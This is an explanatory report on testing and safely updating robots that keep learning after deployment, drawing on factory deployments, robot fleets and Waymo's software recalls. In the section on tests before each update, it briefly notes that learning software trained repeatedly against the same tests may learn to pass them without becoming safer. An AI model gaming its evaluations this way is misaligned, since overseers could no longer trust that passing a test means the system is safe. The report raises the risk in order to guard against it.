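The test plan below is an illustration with invented limits, not an existing standard. It is for a wheeled robot that carries boxes at up to 1 m/s and retrains its driving policy on board. The robot has a separate braking system with its own laser scanner. The tests take place in a closed hall, where a foam dummy on a rail crosses the robot's path at 1.4 m/s.

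| Injected change | How the testers cause it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Fasten 40 kg to one side of the platform | Longer stopping distance, tipping |
| Weak motor | Limit one wheel to 60% of its torque | Drifting out of the lane |
| Slippery floor | Lay an oiled sheet across the aisle | Sliding into the dummy |
| False turning rate | Add 10 degrees per second to the sensor reading | Learning to steer against a turn that is not happening |
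| Late camera images | Delay the picture by 0.3 seconds | Reacting to where the dummy was |

The work takes about 275 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks:

1. Run 300 one-minute deliveries with the released weights frozen, with the dummy crossing in each.
2. Run 60 adaptations for each of the five changes, always starting from the released weights. Each lasts 20 minutes, and the dummy crosses about every 20 seconds at irregular times.
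3. After each adaptation, remove the change, freeze the new weights and repeat ten of the original deliveries.
4. Run 30 longer tests in which a second change arrives before the robot has recovered from the first.
5. Let the robot work normally for 100 hours and count how often it starts to retrain.

The robot fails if it touches the dummy or stops less than 0.2 m from it. It must recover within 15 minutes, lose no more than five percentage points on the original deliveries, and retrain unnecessarily no more than once in the 100 hours. The testers also log every time the braking system intervenes, because it could otherwise hide a dangerous policy.

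If the robot touches nothing in the 300 adaptations, the chance of contact is below 1% per adaptation for this mix of changes. Each change is tested in only 60 adaptations, so the bound for any one change is 5%. The thousands of crossings do not count as separate trials, because all the crossings in one adaptation share the same learning process.

Even 1% is high for a working fleet. If each robot meets one such change a week, the result is compatible with one contact per robot every two years, or one every two weeks in a fleet of 50. The plan finds faults well, but the main safety claim must still rest on the separate braking system, which engineers can test as a fixed device.

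If testers restore the released weights before each trial, they don't test the effects of accumulated changes. After six months in service, a robot may have weights from dozens of successive adaptations. Testers could run a few long chains of adaptations, or the manufacturer could make every robot return to its released weights at regular intervals. Regular resets would keep the robot closer to what the testers examined, but after each one it would have to adapt again to problems such as a worn wheel.

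### Searching for failures in simulation

Testing five faults, each at one strength, covers a small part of what can happen. A simulator can vary the load, the motor strength, the floor and the moment when the person crosses, all together, and software can search for the worst combination. A simple search starts with random combinations, keeps those in which the robot came closest to the person, changes them slightly and repeats. For a robot that learns on the job, each simulated run has to include the learning. If the robot adapts through memory, the search also has to vary what happened before the dangerous moment.

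Such a search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur, because it deliberately visits unlikely situations. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each run. Suppose a person crosses at the worst moment in one in 10,000 real runs but in half the simulated ones. Each simulated run with such a crossing gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 50 collisions, all in this situation, the estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Without importance sampling, it would take about 100,000 runs to produce one collision.

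Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving software. They add that the real mix of situations is hard to model, which can bias the result. In the example, if people cross at the worst moment ten times as often as assumed, the true collision rate is also ten times as high as estimated. The paper also mentions *predictive red-teaming*, in which software predicts whether a policy will succeed in a new setting without running it there.

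A search may find no failures because engineers looked in the wrong places. Its results also apply only to the policy tested, so after retraining, engineers have to repeat the search and rerun the cases that failed earlier.

### Checking the simulator against the robot

A simulated failure rate is useful only if the simulator predicts what the real robot does. Badithela and colleagues measure this by repeating some of the same trials in both. Their estimate of real performance is

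average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

If the simulated average is 0.80 and the robot scores 0.10 lower than its simulated copy in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.70. The paired trials remove the simulator's average bias, and the extra simulations reduce the remaining uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method with a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They took a policy trained on one object, compared its real and simulated performance on 60 objects, and then simulated up to 700 more. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the scores follow the same pattern perfectly and 0 means they share none. Adding the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the researchers' measure, achieving that with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more hardware effort.

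For a second policy, tested with the object in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer helped. The robot succeeded more often from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

How closely a simulation matches reality therefore depends on the policy and the conditions as well as the simulator, so engineers should check the match again after an update. Rare accidents are especially hard to check. If none of the 60 paired trials contains a collision, they provide no evidence that the simulator predicts collisions correctly, even if it predicts ordinary success well. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues require an assessment of the real system in its intended conditions before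 anyone claims that the hardware is safe.

### Tests before each update

Software engineers use *regression tests* to check that a new version can still do what the old one could. For a learning robot, these tests would include the original tasks, every failure found so far and a selection of the fault injections. They are practical for fleet learning and for robots that pause to retrain, but not for a robot that changes its weights while it moves.

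The new policy also has to pass its tests together with its monitor. *SAFECAST* (2026), for example, describes a failure detector that reads the internal signals of a frozen policy and raises an alarm when they cross a threshold set from recorded runs of that policy. Retraining can change the signals, so engineers have to set the threshold again. Even an unchanged policy can need new tests, because *Physical AI* counts a different control rate or length of sensor history as a change to the system.

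*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a procedure for comparing policies fairly. The testers define success in advance, match the starting conditions and alternate the policies within one session without knowing which is running. Someone who didn't write the success criteria scores the results. Otherwise, if the old policy were tested on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change in lighting could be mistaken for an improvement in the policy.

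Frequent updates make it more likely that a harmful one will pass the test. If a test accepts 5% of harmful updates and the learning software proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Software that repeatedly trains against the same tests may also learn to pass them without becoming safer, so testers need some cases that the software never trains on.

A staged release limits the harm from a wrong decision. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which the assessor predicts that vehicles will operate safely only for a limited period ahead. Each period without a failure then supports a stronger prediction. The same approach would let a few robots try an update before the rest of the fleet received it.

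### Robo-COP: testing updates during work

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* on robot arms that tested each update while they worked. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model writes short programs for each task and keeps notes on what worked. The programs call either scripted movements or a learned policy that turns camera images and written instructions into motion. The policy retrains by imitating the robot's own successful movements rather than by reinforcement learning, but both methods raise the same problem of deciding whether to accept an update.

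Robo-COP gives each new policy a trial of up to 25 attempts at the task, with the old policy available as a fallback. It adopts the new policy only if overall success is no more than ten percentage points below the old level and no skill from an earlier update has dropped by more than ten points. A language model must also confirm from the records that the new policy has learned the skills it was trained for. In simulation, these checks rejected five of 12 updates.

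The team compared three versions of the system on ten simulated tasks. Each version made 100 attempts per task while learning, then 50 test attempts with its policy and notes frozen.

| Version | Success while learning | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy never updated, notes updated | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| Policy updated every 30 attempts, no check | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| Robo-COP | 73.2% | 73.8% |

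The checks seem to have prevented some bad updates. On four tasks, Robo-COP rejected its first update. On three of these, the version without checks ended up worse than the version that never updated its policy.

The checks were still fairly weak. If an update lowered the true success rate from 70% to 50%, the updated policy would still reach the required 60% in a 25-attempt trial about 21% of the time, though the other checks might catch it. Robo-COP also scored lower than the version with the unchanged policy on three of the six tasks where it adopted an update. On one of them, taking bananas out of a bin, it scored 72% against 90%.

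On a real arm, the team shortened the trial period to ten attempts and used three tasks, with 20 final tests each. Robo-COP adopted an update for a task with a lidded pot, where success rose from 35% to 70%. It rejected an update for the second task and did not retrain for the third. Success on both was 40% with or without Robo-COP. When the researchers skipped the checks and forced an update on the third task, success was 20%. They conclude that waiting was the right decision, but the difference is eight successes against four in 20 tests, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten.

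In one simulated task, the robot had to sort blocks by their original positions in a stack, and success declined late in the run with all three methods. The version with the unchanged policy averaged 61% over its 100 attempts but only 6% in the final test. The version without checks fell from 62% to 42%, while Robo-COP recovered to 60%. Without this task, Robo-COP's overall lead over the unchanged policy shrinks from 9.0 percentage points to 4.0.

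The 6% result shows that a robot's performance can decline even when its weights are frozen. That version's policy did not change between the first and last attempts, but its notes did, and the final test started from the notes saved after attempt 100. Zhang and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the decline, but rerunning the final test with the notes from attempt 50 would show whether the notes were responsible. A test that runs only when the weights change would have missed the decline, so a robot that keeps notes or a long memory also needs the same fixed tests at regular intervals.

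## Evidence from factories and other workplaces

Records from robots at work can reveal faults that engineers did not think to test for, such as an operator forgetting to load a part. Four deployments published in 2025 and 2026 range from robots with frozen policies to a fleet that receives new weights while it works. The groups that built the systems reported all four deployments themselves, and they mainly measured whether the robots did their jobs.

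### An unfenced motor line in Pohang

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed robot to work on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, in a factory owned by their employer, the robot maker Neuromeka. One arm has a gripper and the other a soldering iron. For each motor, the robot picks up the core, places it in a holder, pushes three cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, and solders them. Skilled workers used to do this by hand because the cables bend and the holes are never in quite the same place.

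Most of the robot's software is conventional. A fixed program sets the order of the steps and runs pre-taught movements, while neural networks handle gripping the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the soldering iron. The networks learned from recordings of people steering the robot by remote control. Gripping took about 8 minutes of recordings, insertion 20 and soldering 4. The paper describes no change to the networks' weights during the production run. The networks respond to current camera images and carry nothing over from one motor to the next, so this robot adapts less than the walking robots with a memory.

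The team had also tried reinforcement learning on the real robot for insertion and soldering. Exploration repeatedly damaged the soldering iron's tip and the cable ends, people often had to intervene, and the policy frequently settled on poor solutions, so the team switched to imitation learning. This is useful evidence about on-robot learning in a factory because the developers had a product to make and abandoned the method for practical reasons.

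The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages. Solder jammed in the feeder once, and the operator twice forgot to load cables, which the robot could not detect. The robot took an average of 159 seconds per motor, not counting slow-downs for people, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

The paper's main quality figure is a 99.4% pass rate for cables (322 of 324). Both failures were black cables, and each motor has only one, so two of the 108 motors (1.9%) needed repair. In both cases the cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent, and then snapped in so suddenly that it vibrated. It looked fully inserted for an instant, and the network that judges success classified the insertion as complete. The program moved on, and the cable settled halfway out. A worker found the faults during routine inspection and fixed each in about 47 seconds.

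Kim and colleagues later added checks for eight kinds of fault, including missing cables and early success signals. In stress tests the checks caught most of these faults, but only 78% of soldering failures, so people still have to inspect the motors.

### How the motor line protected its workers

The robot worked without a fence, and a worker came to it every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts or collect motors. A laser scanner at one corner of the workstation measured the surroundings in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated which parts of the space contained something other than the robot. The robot slowed to 70% of normal speed if an object entered a band extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and stopped if an object entered its working area.

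This safety monitor is itself a learned component. In training, simulated boxes of random size represented people. The only real recordings, less than eight minutes in total, showed the robot working with nobody present. They taught the network to ignore cables and tubes that it had mistaken for obstacles, which made false alarms less likely, but the monitor never trained on a real scan of a person. Kim and colleagues call it a research prototype and say that certification would need more rigorous validation.

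The reason to use a learned monitor was to lose less production time. The team recorded the work on ten motors with people present and replayed the data under different safety rules. The learned monitor lengthened production time by an estimated 9%. A conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table, lengthened it by 23%.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how hard the robot could hit someone. At the reduced speed, 70% of normal, the faster arm carries up to 0.295 joules of energy. This is below the limits they used for the hand (0.49 joules) and chest (1.6 joules) but above the limit for the face (0.11 joules). They considered a blow to the face unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, although a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped cable could have their face at that height. Reducing the speed to about 43% of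 normal would bring the arm within the face limit.

The calculation assumes that the monitor has already slowed the robot. Energy grows with the square of speed, so at full speed the same arm would carry 0.295/0.7² = 0.60 joules, which is above the limit for a hand. A person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 0.3 m band in about a fifth of a second, during which the monitor updates twice. If the monitor missed the person, the remaining protection would be the arm's built-in collision stop. The estimate also covers only blunt, free contact, not burns from the soldering iron or fingers trapped against the table.

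### Seven hours in a shopping mall

Lei and colleagues took a juicing robot to a shopping mall, where its weights were frozen while it served customers. It had learned beforehand, through reinforcement learning under supervision. People gave an average of 115 demonstrations for each of the team's tasks, and the robots then practised for about 12 hours. A person watched each attempt, pressed a key if it succeeded and could end it early for safety.

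The reward was one point for success, minus small deductions for taking longer and for jerky movement. Smooth movement may be safer for people nearby, but the reward contained no term for distance from a person or for contact force.

To speed up the software, the researchers made a version of each policy that computes an action in one step instead of ten. They did not use it for removing the squeezed orange because of the physical risk. In that task the arm had to work in a tight, slippery space, where its commanded position sometimes jumped. The faster version was more sensitive to noise and made the jumps worse, so the robot's movements became less predictable.

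Freezing the policy also meant retraining the robot for one to three hours when the team changed a task substantially. Even after retraining, the robot succeeded only 60% of the time at pouring into a new container.

### Retraining in rounds

The American company Physical Intelligence took the next step and retrained its robots on their own work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Two-armed robots used it to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. They learned in rounds:

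1. The robots attempt the task with fixed weights. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software uses these predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold. It counts every human correction as better.
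4. The policy trains on all the data together with the labels. At work, it receives the instruction to act as in the examples marked "better".

The weights therefore change between rounds and stay fixed during the work. Each retraining starts from the original general-purpose model instead of the previous round's policy, because the team found that this helped avoid drift. A flaw in one round's weights does not carry over directly to the next, although the data that caused it stay in the collection.

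*Throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, more than doubled on espresso and on a mixed laundry task, and the failure rate fell by about half. For T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts per round, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds without any human corrections. Box assembly took 960 attempts per round. Its throughput fell after the first round but reached about twice the starting level after the second, and its success rate improved in both rounds. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

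A robot that fails in fewer of its attempts may still fail nearly as often per hour if it also works faster. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts and completes 10 tasks an hour. It then makes 12.5 attempts an hour, of which 2.5 fail. If retraining halves the failure rate to 10% and doubles the output to 20 tasks an hour, the robot makes 22.2 attempts an hour, of which 2.2 fail. Someone who stands beside it all day sees nearly as many failures as before.

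The reward encourages this speed by subtracting one point for each time step and a large extra penalty for a failed attempt. For espresso, failure could mean spilling the coffee, dropping the metal filter holder or taking longer than 200 seconds. A spill of hot coffee can burn someone, but it lowers the success rate no more than a late coffee does. For box assembly, Amin and colleagues report that most failures were attempts that ran out of time, so a lower failure rate there is mainly evidence of faster work.

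### A fleet that learns while it works

Wang and colleagues updated their robots' weights within minutes of new experience, instead of after a whole round of data collection. Their 16 robots, built by the Chinese company Agibot, shared one policy for eight tasks. Four robots restocked groceries. They filled shelves, returned misplaced items, and loaded a freezer and an open cooler. The other twelve made tea, fruit juice and cocktails and packed shoes into boxes, with three robots on each task. These longer tasks usually took three to five minutes.

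After each attempt, the robot uploaded the record, which typically reached the training software 41 seconds later. The server trained on a roughly equal mix of old and new data and sent out new weights every 50 training steps. The weights typically reached the robots 38 seconds later, and each robot loaded them before its next attempt. The weights therefore stayed constant during an attempt but could change between attempts.

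The fleet started from 652 hours of earlier recordings. In almost 188 of those hours, people had deliberately steered the robots into failures and awkward situations, so that the software could learn which actions to avoid. The fleet then learned at work for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
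| Imitating successful runs and human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Method of Amin and colleagues, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning on earlier recordings | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| The same, then learning at work | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 that the paper calls a 95% success rate combines two measures. Each grocery attempt counted as either a success or a failure. On the long tasks, trained evaluators scored each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. A robot could therefore score 0.91 on tea and still make a mistake on one step in many of its attempts.

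Human operators watched the robots and took over when they thought an attempt needed correcting. The software stored these corrections like any other experience. Wang and colleagues do not say how often the operators stepped in or why, so the gain from 0.88 to 0.95 is a result for robots and operators learning together, and it gives little indication of what would have happened during those four hours without the operators.

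### Task success and safety

The four deployments measured safety much less closely than performance.

| Deployment | When the weights change | Main measurements | Information about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor line | Never during the run | Sound cables, time per motor | Estimated collision energy, time lost to slowing and stopping |
| Juicing robot | Never in the mall | Hours without a failed task | Early stops during training, not counted |
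| Espresso, laundry and boxes | Between rounds | Success rate, completions per hour | Spills and drops, counted with other failures |
| Fleet of 16 | Between attempts | Task scores, time per task | Human takeovers, not counted |

None of the four gives a count of near misses or contacts with people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their learning method does not explicitly model safety. The motor line has the most safety information, but it is also the system that learned least.

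A robot can also be good at finishing its task and still be unsafe. Lei and colleagues had people pull at towels, drag blocks and twist against a robot hand for up to four seconds, and the robots still finished nearly all of these tasks. A factory owner would welcome this persistence, but if someone's hand is in the way, a robot that keeps pushing until it succeeds may be more dangerous than one that gives up. The reported success rates do not measure the force on the person.

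Records of human takeovers could supply much of the missing evidence. If operators noted whether they stepped in to save the task or to protect someone, ordinary supervision would yield a near-miss rate for the fleet and show whether that rate rose after an update.

Even good records from short runs would provide limited evidence. By the 3/n rule, five hours on the motor line without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about one every 1 hour and 43 minutes. The rule does not apply directly to the fleet, because its policy kept changing.

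### One bad update in a whole fleet

Mechanical faults usually appear in one robot at a time, but a flaw in shared weights affects the whole fleet, so buying more robots does not spread the risk. In Wang and colleagues' system, 99% of policy updates arrived within 55 seconds. With tasks of three to five minutes, nearly the whole fleet could be running a flawed policy about six minutes after the server sent it.

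Such a flaw can start with a wrong label. Suppose a robot puts a carton on the shelf but swings it through the space where a worker usually stands, and an operator marks the attempt as successful. The software then rates the actions in that attempt more highly, and robots at other sites become more likely to swing cartons the same way. Their attempts also succeed and become training data. The large store of older recordings supplies about half of each training batch, which slows this process but does not correct the label.

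The average score across tasks can rise even when performance on one task gets worse. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, imitating successful runs and human corrections raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.85, but the score for making tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. A difference that small could be due to chance. If the drop was real, a company that approved updates on the overall score would have sent its tea-making robots a slightly worse policy. Similarly, when Amin and colleagues' robots assembled boxes, success rose after the first round while throughput fell.

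How much a staged release helps depends on how long engineers take to notice a flaw. In one eight-hour run, Wang and colleagues' 16 robots made 1,604 attempts, or about 12.5 per robot per hour. If 500 robots worked at that pace and an update caused a dangerous movement once in 1,000 attempts, they would make about six dangerous movements in the hour engineers might need to notice and withdraw the update. If only five robots had received the update, they would most likely make none in that hour.

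However, the small group has to run long enough to reveal the flaw. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a flaw that causes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without one, which is 48 hours for five robots. A fleet that sends new weights every 50 training steps cannot wait two days for each version, so the operator would have to combine many small updates into an occasional large one, which would slow learning somewhat. If the flaw is there, the five robots will make about three dangerous movements in those 48 hours, so it would be sensible to run them behind a fence.

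The choice of robots also matters, because five robots that fill flat shelves would not expose a mistake that happens only when a freezer door is open.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. It is quick if every robot keeps the previous weights in its own memory, because the robot can then switch back even without contact with the server. The robot should first finish or safely abandon its task, since changing policies halfway through lifting a box could cause an accident. Rollback cannot reverse an injury, and it leaves the misleading data on the server, so the next training run may reproduce the flaw. Wang and colleagues number each version of their training data, which would help engineers find out which data a faulty policy was trained on. They do not describe staged release or rollback.

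The most dependable protection is again a separate safety system that updates cannot change. If an update then gave the robots at every site a bad policy, they could drop cartons, but the safety system would still keep them from hitting anyone at full speed.

### How conventional robots have hurt people

Official American records cover a much longer period than these deployments, but they mostly describe conventional machines. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in the federal census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

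*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports that employers sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mostly resulted in amputated fingers or fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

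A fatal accident at a car-parts factory in Alabama in June 2016 was typical of those that happen during troubleshooting. According to the US Department of Labor, an assembly line stopped, and a 20-year-old woman and three colleagues entered a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA cited the company for failing to use procedures that keep machines from starting during servicing.

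Neither study reports an injury from a robot that was learning at the time. This is weak evidence that learning robots are safe, because few were in use in those years and the employers' reports are short descriptions that need not mention what kind of software controlled the machine. The records also omit how many hours people spent near robots, so researchers cannot use them to calculate an injury rate to compare with that of a new design.

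People approach a robot when something has gone wrong, and learning could make this more dangerous. Some robots, such as Domberg and Schildbach's model car, retrain when they get an unexpected sensor reading. If a factory arm with a faulty sensor followed the same rule, it could start making unfamiliar movements just as a technician walks over to look. Cutting the power to the motors protects the technician whatever the policy has learned, but a pause button that leaves the software running might not. A robot in a fleet should also not load new weights while anyone is inside its enclosure.

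### Humanoids leaving their enclosures

Much of this protection comes from fences, which makers of humanoid robots now want to remove. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a two-legged robot designed to work close to people. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company's chief business officer said a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls.

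Agility says that Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI software to detect when it is near someone, then stops or sits down if necessary. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Sitting is a sensible safe state for a robot that may topple when its motors cut out, but it takes time and clear floor space. Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds (23 kg) and would have to lower that load too. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than wheeled robots and pose a greater risk.

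Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours and were in use at nine customers' sites in September. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the 3/n rule would exclude only injury rates above about one in 22,000 hours. More importantly, the earlier models worked behind barriers. Their hours are evidence about how well Digit walks and lifts and how well barriers work, but provide almost no information on how often the new robot would fail to notice a person beside it.

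The news report does not say whether Digit's weights change while it works. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics promises to measure how often its AI models fail and to monitor deployed robots for poor performance, unforeseen conditions and *model drift*, a decline in how well a model works over time. A robot with frozen weights also needs this monitoring, because its surroundings change.

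Part of the safety system comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which in June announced a set of safety hardware and software for robots and named Agility as the first company to build parts of it into its own system (NVIDIA, 2026). Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety* reports that the two companies will check Digit's safety software and AI components against industrial standards in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before an outside body does the final certification. The outside certification will be more independent evidence than the laboratory's checks, because NVIDIA also supplies the robot's computer and so has an interest in the result.

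Certifiers may lack suitable rules. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within 18 months but reports that standards for unfenced models are far from ready. He also warns that polished demonstrations take place under ideal conditions and do not show how robots handle rare, confusing situations.

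Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data, who argues that people should trust makers that can show how their robots learn from every unexpected event and failure. Cass thinks humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the systems needed for this. iMerit sells services for such systems, but his argument is reasonable because a maker that never learns from near misses will repeat them. However, learning this way would also keep replacing the policy that a certifier had examined, and it would need the protection against bad updates that Wang and colleagues' fleet lacked.

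Few workers encounter these machines yet. Shipments of humanoids quadrupled in 2026, but *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most are still in laboratories and showrooms. If the next official records show few injuries, that could be only because hardly anyone had worked beside a humanoid.

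## Evidence from public roads

Few people encounter humanoid robots at work yet, but thousands of driverless taxis already carry passengers. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars drive among the public all day, and US law requires the company to report safety defects, so outsiders can see how some of its software updates turned out.

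### Where the learning happens

Manufacturers report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes a fault to the software version it released on 20 August 2025 and says a version released on 5 November fixed it. Waymo's staff prepare and validate a new version centrally, then install it on the cars in stages. If the new version contains retrained networks, this is fleet learning with a test before release.

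Neither this report nor a later one on freeways describes a car that changes its weights while driving. Both identify the affected cars by their software and what it allows them to do. This would make little sense if each car learned separately, because two cars with the same version could then behave differently. This evidence covers only Waymo, but *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that driving policies are often "updated only through offline retraining cycles".

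The two recall reports do not mention reinforcement learning. They describe changes by their effect, such as a new way of predicting what other road users will do, and leave open whether engineers retrained a network or rewrote ordinary code. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues at Waymo added reinforcement learning to a policy that imitated human drivers, which cut failures in the hardest simulated scenarios by more than 38%. This research does not establish whether Waymo's cars on the road use reinforcement learning.

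### A new release and an old rule

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers must stop and wait, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Two features combined to cause the fault. The software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. The August release then changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove past to clear the road. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a test of either feature alone could have missed the fault.

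| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
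| 12 and 14 January 2026 | School buses in Austin, Texas, are involved in new incidents |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

A software *recall* is mostly paperwork. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so none had to go to a workshop. The recall report links 12 police citations to the fault and says that no collision resulted. But in one of the incidents, a car in Austin stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

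### Whether the repair worked

In December 2025 Waymo said its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the lawyer for Austin's school district, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, complained that five of 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its updates. Installation began that day and took 12 days, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

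The January incidents are harder to dismiss because every affected car had the fix by then. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in School Transportation News. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, is also examining the Austin cases.

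The query of 6 November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. A query is a request for information that can lead to a wider recall. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

A majority of violations after the fix is compatible with a large improvement, though not with a complete repair, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the following year contained perhaps 36 weeks of school. If the fix had prevented three quarters of the violations per week, and the number of cars had stayed the same, the 36 weeks would have produced as many violations as the nine. Outsiders can't work out the true rate, because NHTSA's filing treats the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny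 blog post, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026) and nobody has published how often the cars meet a stopped school bus.

Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of violations because someone has to record the car and the authorities have to act on the recording. The first case in Waymo's report never led to a citation. A count from the cars' logs, checked by someone outside the company, would be much better evidence.

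A repair could pass its tests and still be incomplete. In its report, Waymo says that validation was successful but does not describe the tests. Suppose the updated software still drove past the bus in one encounter out of 200. A test with 100 encounters would find no failure about 61% of the time, and ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 600 encounters without a failure. More tests would not help if they all reproduced the cause that engineers already knew about. The later incidents may have had a second cause with the same visible result, which NHTSA's query is meant to determine.

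None of these cars is known to have been learning on the road, so the failures are not evidence that on-robot learning is dangerous. They do give an idea of how hard it is to fix a fault even without such learning. Waymo had one shared software version, recordings from its cars, engineers who could look for the cause, and time to test. It still needed eight weeks after the first known case to update every car, and a year later the regulator was asking whether the fix had worked. If each car had retrained itself, engineers would have had to diagnose each policy separately, and a fix tested on one car might not have worked on the next.

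### Closed lanes and police signals

School buses look much the same every day, but a freeway lane can be open in the afternoon and full of workers at night, with only a row of cones marking the change.

Waymo's trouble with such lanes began months before its November recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The update was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, slow down in them and give them priority over other hazards.

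The closures continued to cause problems in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that Waymo updated the software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but three more cars drove into a coned-off lane on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

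The date of the last incident matters because it shows whether the newest update had already gone out. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates a three-car incident on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the update. This may be a separate event, one of the first eight cases, or one of the two dates may be wrong. Either way, all 11 cases came after the June repair.

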